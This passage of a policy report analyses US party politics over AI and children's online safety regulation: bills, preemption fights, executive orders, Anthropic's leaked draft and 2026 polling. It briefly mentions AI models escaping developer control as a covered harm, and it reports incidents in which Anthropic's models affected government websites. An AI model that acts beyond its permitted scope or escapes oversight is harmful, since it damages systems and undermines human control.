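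The piracy bill also shows that early agreement can collapse even if nobody proposes anything stronger. The Senate committee voted unanimously before most of the public had heard of the issue. Once millions of people had examined the details, politicians had a reason to reconsider them.

### Children's safety online

The Kids Online Safety Act, which the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn first introduced in 2022, has lasted much longer. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent their design features from causing certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* reports that the Senate passed the bill 91–3 in 2024. One Democrat, Wyden, and two Republicans, Mike Lee and Rand Paul, voted against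 it, so support differed between the parties by only two or three percentage points.

This agreement is hard to attribute to a weak tool, since a company that breached the duty could face large fines. The subject probably helped, because neither party wants children harmed, and so did the witnesses, as the best-known campaigners were parents whose children had died. One of them, Maurine Molak, has travelled from Texas to Washington more than 20 times to meet legislators, according to The Record.

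The bill died in the House, where Republican leaders worried about free speech. Speaker Mike Johnson reportedly called it "overbroad". Opponents argue that platforms would remove useful material, such as information about healthy eating or being gay, to avoid being blamed for harm. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who has followed the bill for five years without taking a side, told The Record that what counts as reasonable could change from one administration to the next. Legislators who trust the current administration to decide this may not trust its successor.

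On 5 March 2026, the Senate passed an update to the 1998 law on children's online privacy, extending its protection to teenagers, and no senator objected (Washington Times, 2026). The same day, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved another package of online protections for children, the KIDS Act, along party lines (Bloomberg Government, *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress*, 2026). The problem and the policy area were much the same, so neither can explain why only the House committee divided.

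The House package contained a version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the duty of care. It instead required "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms. The package would also have overridden state laws on similar subjects. In *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, Bernard (2026) adds that companies would have had to treat users as minors only if they knew the users were minors or had wilfully ignored the signs. Critics of the package included safety campaigners and state attorneys general.

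In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a new version. It let states pass stricter laws, and several of its rules applied if a company should have known a user's age, even if it did not. They also added a version of the children's privacy bill but did not restore the duty of care. Bernard suggests that Guthrie may have wanted Democratic votes because the Republican majority was so thin.

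The House passed the new version 267–117 on 29 June, under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Republicans voted 162–32 for the bill and Democrats 104–85, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for LEGISLATIVE DAY OF JUNE 29, 2026* (2026). The party gap in support for the bill was −28 points, compared with −100 in the committee's party-line vote in March.

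Some critics thought the bill was too weak and others thought it threatened free speech, so the negative gap does not show which party wanted stricter rules for companies. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Pallone assuring parents who wanted more that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling".

The argument then continued mainly between the two chambers. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal jointly rejected the House bill because it lacks the duty of care (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the senators' own version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It did so by voice vote, and approved three bills on children and AI in the same way (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee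 Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The Record reported that month that passage by the end of the session in January looked unlikely, because House leaders still opposed the duty of care and the Senate sponsors would not accept a bill without it.

### Preemption as a trigger

The House package attracted Democrats only after it stopped overriding stricter state laws. Such preemption had also helped to block a general privacy law. Jacobson and colleagues do not treat preemption as a separate trigger, and they could hardly have found it in their cases, because one state's legislature cannot cancel another state's laws. A framework based on state laws may therefore omit one of the main reasons why similar bills divide Congress.

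Party leaders can also use preemption to link one bill to another. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that groups within the White House disagreed about how far a deal on children's safety should override state AI laws. Joining the two could win votes for AI preemption from members who want to protect children. It could equally turn a popular children's bill into an argument about states' power over AI companies, which would be subsystem shopping with the opposite result.

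### Whether early agreement rests on weak tools

Jacobson and colleagues warn that the early agreement on AI may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a duty to notify people because it costs businesses little and implies that using AI is acceptable. Democrats may accept the same duty because they cannot get anything stronger, or because they hope to build on it later. In that case, the parties would be supporting the same bill for different reasons and would divide as soon as somebody proposed a stricter one.

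The survey supports this warning better than the laws do. Most legislators wanted to start regulating, but Democrats were much more likely to want formal regulation. In Illinois, by contrast, most Republicans seem to have kept supporting the hiring rules when the legislature strengthened them. Jacobson and colleagues use the remark about dipping a toe in the water to illustrate the Democrats' supposed strategy, but a Republican made it. Flowers's worry about giving employers cover is better evidence, though it is one legislator's opinion.

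The children's bills suggest that a bill's weakness can also divide the parties. Between March and June the House package became stricter on companies, and Democratic support rose. The March version was weak and would also have stopped states from going further. People who want strict rules can vote for a weak law as a first step, but they have good reason to oppose one that prevents further steps. Guthrie and Pallone still reached the June agreement partly by leaving out the duty of care. But the Senate had passed that duty with only three votes against, and two years later its committee approved it again.

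Jacobson and colleagues expect agreement on AI to become harder as developers organise their lobbying and the technology's risks become more specific. Events in the states so far give some reason to doubt this. The political scientist David Primo says in WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states*, a report on the 2026 legislative season, that big technology companies have "scrambled" the usual alignment of left and right. According to the same report, legislators in most states wanted to regulate AI. But most of the legislators in the 2021 survey had also wanted regulation, and they disagreed about how to do it.

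## Where politicians of each party stand on AI regulation

Neither party had a settled position on AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, Mehlman and Perault (2024) argued that the new divide was over whether to trust government to write good AI rules, with Democrats and Republicans on both sides. Perault heads AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has fought many AI rules, so he is not a neutral observer. But the paper's examples of agreement across parties were real. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, wrote an AI accountability bill together, though they had failed to agree on how to regulate app stores. Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, a Republican and a Democrat from California, both opposed creating a new agency for AI.

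Since then the presidents of the two parties have taken opposite positions, while members of Congress have mostly kept dividing within their parties.

### Biden's order and Trump's repeal

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about the models' training and share safety test results. The order also covered discrimination, workers and privacy. His administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards. Air Street Press, an investor's blog, pointed out a year later that the order's requirements were mostly about notification and affected only a handful of companies.

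The Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration* quotes the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which said President Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and promised to repeal it. Donald Trump had already told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. He revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

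Much of the Republican attack on Biden's AI executive order concerned speech and liberal bias rather than dangerous models. A narrower order would have given Republicans less to object to, though they might still have opposed it because it came from Biden.

Vice President JD Vance told world leaders at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that countries would succeed in AI by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that in March NIST told its partner scientists to drop the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and that in June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

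The administration dropped the word "safety" but kept some of the work. Its rules for federal agencies' own use of AI borrowed language from Biden's, and its AI Action Plan directed the renamed centre to test the most advanced models for national security risks. The German Marshall Fund advises European officials to talk to Americans about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children, and to avoid the label "AI safety". This would define the problem in a less partisan way, in the terms Jacobson and colleagues use in their study of the first state AI laws.

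### California's fight among Democrats

Democrats were on both sides of most of the first big legislative fight over AI safety, which took place in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if their failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

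OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi. Eight California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, to veto it. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models.

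A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give whistleblowers an anonymous way to raise concerns. Fines reach $1 million per violation. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which the German Marshall Fund calls almost identical.

Democrats control both states, but Republicans elsewhere have proposed similar bills. The German Marshall Fund counted nine state bills of this kind, of which Democrats proposed four, Republicans proposed four, and one had sponsors from both parties. Utah's version would also make developers publish plans for protecting children. Sponsorship is weaker evidence of a party's position than a vote, since a legislator can introduce a bill that most of the party dislikes. But it does show that some Republicans are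 willing to sponsor rules modelled on California's, at least when those rules mostly require disclosure.

### The 99–1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years by adding a moratorium to that year's budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. Members were also voting on taxes and health spending, so the vote is a poor measure of their views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

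In the Senate, Ted Cruz led the effort to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans objected because they valued their own states' AI laws, or because the proposal put popular internet grants at risk. Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators also opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first agreed to a compromise with Cruz under which the moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. But the exemptions would not have protected rules that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase critics thought could cover almost anything. Blackburn abandoned the deal, saying it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to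 MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. She then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, together with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins.

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment that left states free to impose stricter rules on AI companies (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Democrats, counting the two independents who sit with them, voted 47–0 and Republicans voted 52–1, a gap of 2 percentage points. The gap had been 100 points in the Senate's 2017 vote on internet privacy and 94 points in its 2018 vote on net neutrality.

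The vote overstates how much senators agreed, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that he blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" who wanted to "mandate woke AI", but did not mention the Republican officials who opposed the moratorium. Not all of the moratorium's opponents rejected preemption in principle. Blackburn and Cantwell objected to cancelling state rules without replacing them. Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell says the result gives senators a chance to work on a federal framework.

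### The price of overriding state laws

Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a task force to sue states whose AI laws conflicted with federal policy. The order exempted state laws on child safety, probably with Republicans like Blackburn in mind. It also told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with AI laws it considered onerous, much as the administration has used broadband grants against California's net neutrality law. The German Marshall Fund reports that many legal experts expected court challenges, because only Congress can preempt state laws.

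In Congress, supporters of preemption began to offer more in exchange for it.

| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New duties for AI companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz's moratorium, July 2025 | Ten-year ban | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and withheld grants | None | Signed; lawyers expected court challenges |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year | House Democrats rejected it |
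| Senate talks, September 2026 | Federal law would override them | Duty to design against catastrophic risks | No published text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Override of some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Checks by outside evaluators | Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause |

The June draft, which proposed preempting state laws for three years, had a sponsor from each party, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats nevertheless rejected it within hours, and that labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced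 AI.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which became the main AI safety bill before Congress. Safety advocates much prefer it to Anthropic's later competing proposal, partly because it is stricter about who may evaluate models.

The Senate talks involved Thune, by then the majority leader, along with Cruz and Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that they were considering a duty of care for developers of the most capable models. They were also considering letting the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, a decision the company could challenge in court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should test the models. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts on testing, while Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic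 biological or nuclear threats.

Republican leaders find these tools hard to consider. House Republicans had refused for two years to accept a duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act, partly because they worried about its effect on free speech. A duty to prevent a biological attack raises fewer questions about online speech, and concern about weapons fits a national security argument Republicans already make. That may be why Cruz, who wanted to ban state AI laws in 2025, was discussing a federal power to block models a year later.

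### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

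Outside evaluators would check companies' models and report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. State laws on child safety and civil rights would remain in force.

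Those two exceptions make political sense, since one protects Blackburn's priorities and the other those of civil rights groups, which had withdrawn their support for a national privacy bill in 2024.

Anthropic's draft bill instead offended advocates of AI safety. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

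Anthropic said its preemption wording was "not precise enough". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and did not contain everything it eventually wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept.

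David Sacks, Trump's most prominent AI adviser, had the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. But he also wrote that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

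### Promises at the White House

AI companies started asking for limits in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development under government oversight in an essay published on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all four of the biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The government was less eager for limits. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes Sacks as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says in its headline that Trump and Congress "are not rushing to act".

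On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The terms resemble some of what safety advocates want, but a company would not break the law by failing to keep them.

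Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists his proposals for Congress: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Under his proposals, the government could also block training or release. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. Congress had passed no new law on the subject in the eleven weeks since his first essay.

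### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He wrote that a large company can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if it sells a single family of models, but that businesses customising many small models could not. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

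People on the left make a similar accusation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Mehlman and Perault describe an earlier British parliamentary report on AI that quoted both Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration. The two organizations usually disagree about technology policy, but both warned that large companies might cite distant risks to win rules that suited them.

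The critics object to different things, however. Sacks fears rules so strict that only Anthropic and its largest rivals can afford to comply. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests led to a bill too weak to restrain the company. Stricter rules would address Hashim's criticism but add to Sacks's concern. Exempting small companies would address much of Sacks's public criticism, so his reaction to a bill with that exemption would show whether he objects to the cost for start-ups or to binding safety rules in general.

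### Republican factions

Sacks belongs to what the commentator Anton Leicht calls the "tech right", the investors and officials who favour rapid development and light regulation. Leicht argues in *The Devil You Know*, written before Trump's December 2025 order, that they have influence but could easily lose it. They brought Trump expertise, business contacts and money, but few voters in competitive states. They therefore do best on subjects the public ignores, which no longer include AI.

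Populists such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri worry more about jobs and the power of large technology companies. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. Blackburn belongs to a third group, whose main concern is children. Its members can support strong rules for chatbots without worrying much that a future model might escape human control.

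Leicht also suggests why Sacks attacks safety advocates when populists are more hostile to technology. He writes that there were "no AI safety senators", so attacking the safety movement offended nobody important in the party, while dismissing fears about jobs or children would have started a fight among Republicans. Leicht wanted the tech right and safety advocates to strike a deal, and he flatters neither side. His account is somewhat out of date, because Thune and Cruz were negotiating over catastrophic risks by September 2026. Sacks can no longer attack every law addressing those risks without opposing his party's leaders.

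Some Republican senators also dislike how AI companies talk about AI. In Curi (2026), *Washington's message to AI execs*, John Curtis of Utah says he can hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curtis was criticising how badly the industry sells its products to the public, so his remark is little evidence of his views on regulation.

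### Democratic factions

Democrats disagree more about what to regulate first than about whether to regulate AI companies. Unions and their allies emphasise jobs, and civil rights groups emphasise discrimination by software that screens tenants or job applicants. Legislators such as Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, have made catastrophic risk a central concern. All three groups have reason to oppose federal preemption, because each has won something in the states. In October 2026, for instance, Bores accused OpenAI of making vague proposals while trying to stop states from regulating.

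The party's pro-growth wing was strong enough to defeat SB 1047 in 2024, but its members have shifted since then. Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, opposed that bill. In October 2026 he told Curi that people "cannot trust billionaires" to keep them safe. That is a very different emphasis, though it does not strictly contradict his earlier position, since he said in 2024 that he wanted guardrails but thought the bill was badly designed.

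Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wants to make AI a campaign issue. He told Curi that Democrats should attack data centres, the industry's political money and Trump's closeness to "tech billionaires", and "go on offense to protect workers and kids". His list does not include catastrophic risk. If more Democrats take his advice, voters may associate the party with hostility to AI companies well before they associate it with testing models for dangerous abilities.

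Republicans disagree most over whether the government should impose binding rules on AI companies at all, while Democrats disagree most over priorities and how much to concede to get a federal law. Klobuchar and Cruz still negotiated over catastrophic risks despite these divisions. Preemption is the issue most likely to divide the parties, but even there, almost every Republican senator sided with the Democrats in the 2025 vote, and Trahan was willing to sponsor a three-year freeze.

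### Money in the midterms

The technology industry prepared for the 2026 elections with Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but cannot give money to candidates). It announced more than $100 million in funding in 2025, much of it from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Its model was Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry had used to defeat a few critics and frighten the rest. Leicht doubts that this will work for AI. Few politicians had strong feelings about cryptocurrency, so they had little reason not to give way. But voters do care about AI, and a candidate can benefit from being opposed by big technology companies.

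Leading the Future named Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both groups set out to support candidates from both parties, presumably because a cause that depends on one party suffers whenever that party loses. As a result, neither the industry's money nor the reformers' money goes to only one party.

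The donors' own positions are not stable either, so a politician who wanted to follow the industry's lead would struggle to identify it. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a memo calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. According to VandeHei and Allen, it proposed that developers prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

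### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic may do more than campaign money to associate AI safety with one party. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by 2–1 in September (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

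Anthropic wanted limits on the government, whereas most AI safety bills limit companies. Politicians' support for limits on government surveillance has often depended on who was president, so Democrats have an obvious reason to sympathise with Anthropic while Trump is in office. Republicans may start to see safety rules for companies as the project of a firm that fought the military. A voter who hears only that Anthropic and Trump are at odds could easily confuse the two kinds of limits.

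Relations had improved enough by late September for Amodei to attend the White House gathering. They soured again after Anthropic told officials on 8 October about safety incidents in which its models had affected government websites, which Amodei had not mentioned. One official complained to Curi that Anthropic was "hiding the ball", while the company said it had reported the incidents once its reviews were complete. Officials were angry about disclosure, which could equally have led the administration to want stricter reporting rules.

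*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, though AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Democrats who want a safety law will then be in the majority party, but they will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto by Trump.

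## What voters of each party think about AI regulation

Politicians within each party disagree about AI, but their voters are fairly united. In many surveys from 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to regulate AI. The gap between the parties is usually small on whether there should be rules, and larger on how fast AI is moving and whether the United States needs to lead the world in it.

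### How worried each party is

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. The share who said "too quickly" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The same two organisations funded a similar poll in May (AP-NORC, 2026).

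Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also report, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties hardly differed on this, but the goal is easy to support because few people want humans to lose control of AI, and the question did not mention what the government might have to do to prevent it.

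In September, Politico asked over 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the results by 2024 presidential vote. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 70% saw at least a "moderate" chance, as did 60% of Donald Trump's. The 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity were evenly split between the two groups.

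The same poll found a slightly larger difference over what to do. Among Harris voters, 58% said AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause in development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Another 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted companies to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. These figures leave out people who didn't vote in 2024, so they are only roughly comparable with figures for Democrats and Republicans.

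In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Most of the public may therefore relate more easily to a bill about bioweapons and cyberattacks than to one about models escaping control, although AI safety bills usually cover both.

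### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) show that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

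Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, because Republicans had become less worried and Democrats more so.

The table shows that change and the responses to two other Pew Research Center questions, both from *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults. The Republican figure for 2023 is calculated from the nine-point fall that Anderson and Bishop report. A positive gap means Democrats were warier than Republicans.

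| Position | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
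| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | 12 |

Democrats became warier relative to Republicans on all three questions. The largest change was in confidence in the government, where the gap between the parties moved 29 points and reversed. Biden was president during the earlier survey and Trump during the later one, so this looks much like how opinion on surveillance changes with the president's party.

The reversal seems to have happened quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so. The question had different wording, so these figures do not belong in the same series, but they show that Republicans already trusted the United States more on this than Democrats did.

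Even so, most Republicans still lacked confidence in the government a year into Trump's second term. Their distrust fell by nine points while Democrats' distrust rose by 20. Overall distrust barely changed, so national figures alone would not show the reversal between the parties. Fox News likewise found in January 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, much the same as in 2023.

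The change of president cannot explain everything in the table. The share of Democrats worried about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, when Biden was president, and by only five more points over the next two years. Democrats may trust AI companies less because the companies' executives have grown closer to Trump, but they could also be reacting to the products or to news about jobs.

People can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want regulation. They may expect officials to write clumsy rules or none at all. Democrats with these doubts probably expect no rules more often than clumsy ones, because Democrats are also the most likely to complain that the government has done too little.

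### Support for rules in general

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a mid-September survey of 1,074 likely voters. Rasmussen pays for its own polls and sells subscriptions to the results. In the survey, 64% said the government needs to regulate AI, while 26% said it needs to stay out of the way and let the free market decide. The question's wording encouraged people to answer according to their general view of government, but most still favored regulation. In 2010, Rasmussen found that only 21% wanted the FCC to regulate the internet.

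This table compares the parties in five polls from 2026. In every row, a higher figure means more support for treating AI companies strictly.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour regulating AI (Vanderbilt University, March) | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| The AI industry needs guardrails (AI Policy Institute, June) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (online survey, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
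| Government should review the most advanced models before wide release (AI Policy Institute, summer) | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (University of Pennsylvania, February–March) | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The Vanderbilt result, from Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), is the only one in which Republicans supported regulation more than Democrats did. The five-point difference could easily be due to chance, but it makes a large Democratic lead on that question unlikely.

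The last row comes from a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center asked people how far the government had gone in regulating AI, with answers including "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports the answers by party. Overall, 65% said too little and 8% too much.

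That question probably produced such a large gap because it asks people to judge a Republican government's record. A Republican who wants strict rules but trusts Trump can answer "about the right amount", while a Democrat who wants the same rules has no reason to. This makes it more striking that 53% of Republicans said their own party's government had done too little.

Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* reports the figures on guardrails, which come from a survey of 1,007 likely voters. Two of the rows come from the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stronger safety rules. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible" and reports that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. However, the institute's poll on reviewing models, described in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats,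 Republicans feel about AI?*, found a modest but not negligible gap of 12 points.

Organisations with no obvious stake in AI rules have found much the same level of support as advocacy groups, which can choose questions that favour their cause and use words few people dislike, such as "guardrails". In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. If Republicans were 30% of that sample, at most 30% of them could have opposed the standards, even if every opponent was a Republican.

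In a Fox News survey run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm, 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

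Voters also seem comfortable with policy tools that divide legislators. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* that voters of both parties in electoral battlegrounds strongly supported a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. Jacobson and colleagues had found that state legislators differed widely on how much capacity the government should have in AI.

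Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) surveyed 2,257 likely voters online in November. Asked which of two concerns about regulating AI worried them more, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same one. On regulating business in general, the parties split, with 65% of Democrats choosing one concern and 61% of Republicans choosing the other. Republicans therefore do not yet seem to judge AI rules by their usual view of regulation, although many of them judged net neutrality that way when a question mentioned it.

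It is harder to say whether the gap on rules has grown. Pew Research Center's *Democrats and Republicans alike are more concerned about insufficient government regulation* (2023) found that people in both parties worried more about too little regulation of chatbots than too much. TIME reported AI Policy Institute polling from before mid-2024 in which 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanted policy to stop AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of the policies in the institute's 2026 questions, by five and 12 points. That change would fit the movement in Pew's series, but the institute asked about different policies each time, so the questions could account for all of it.

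### State laws

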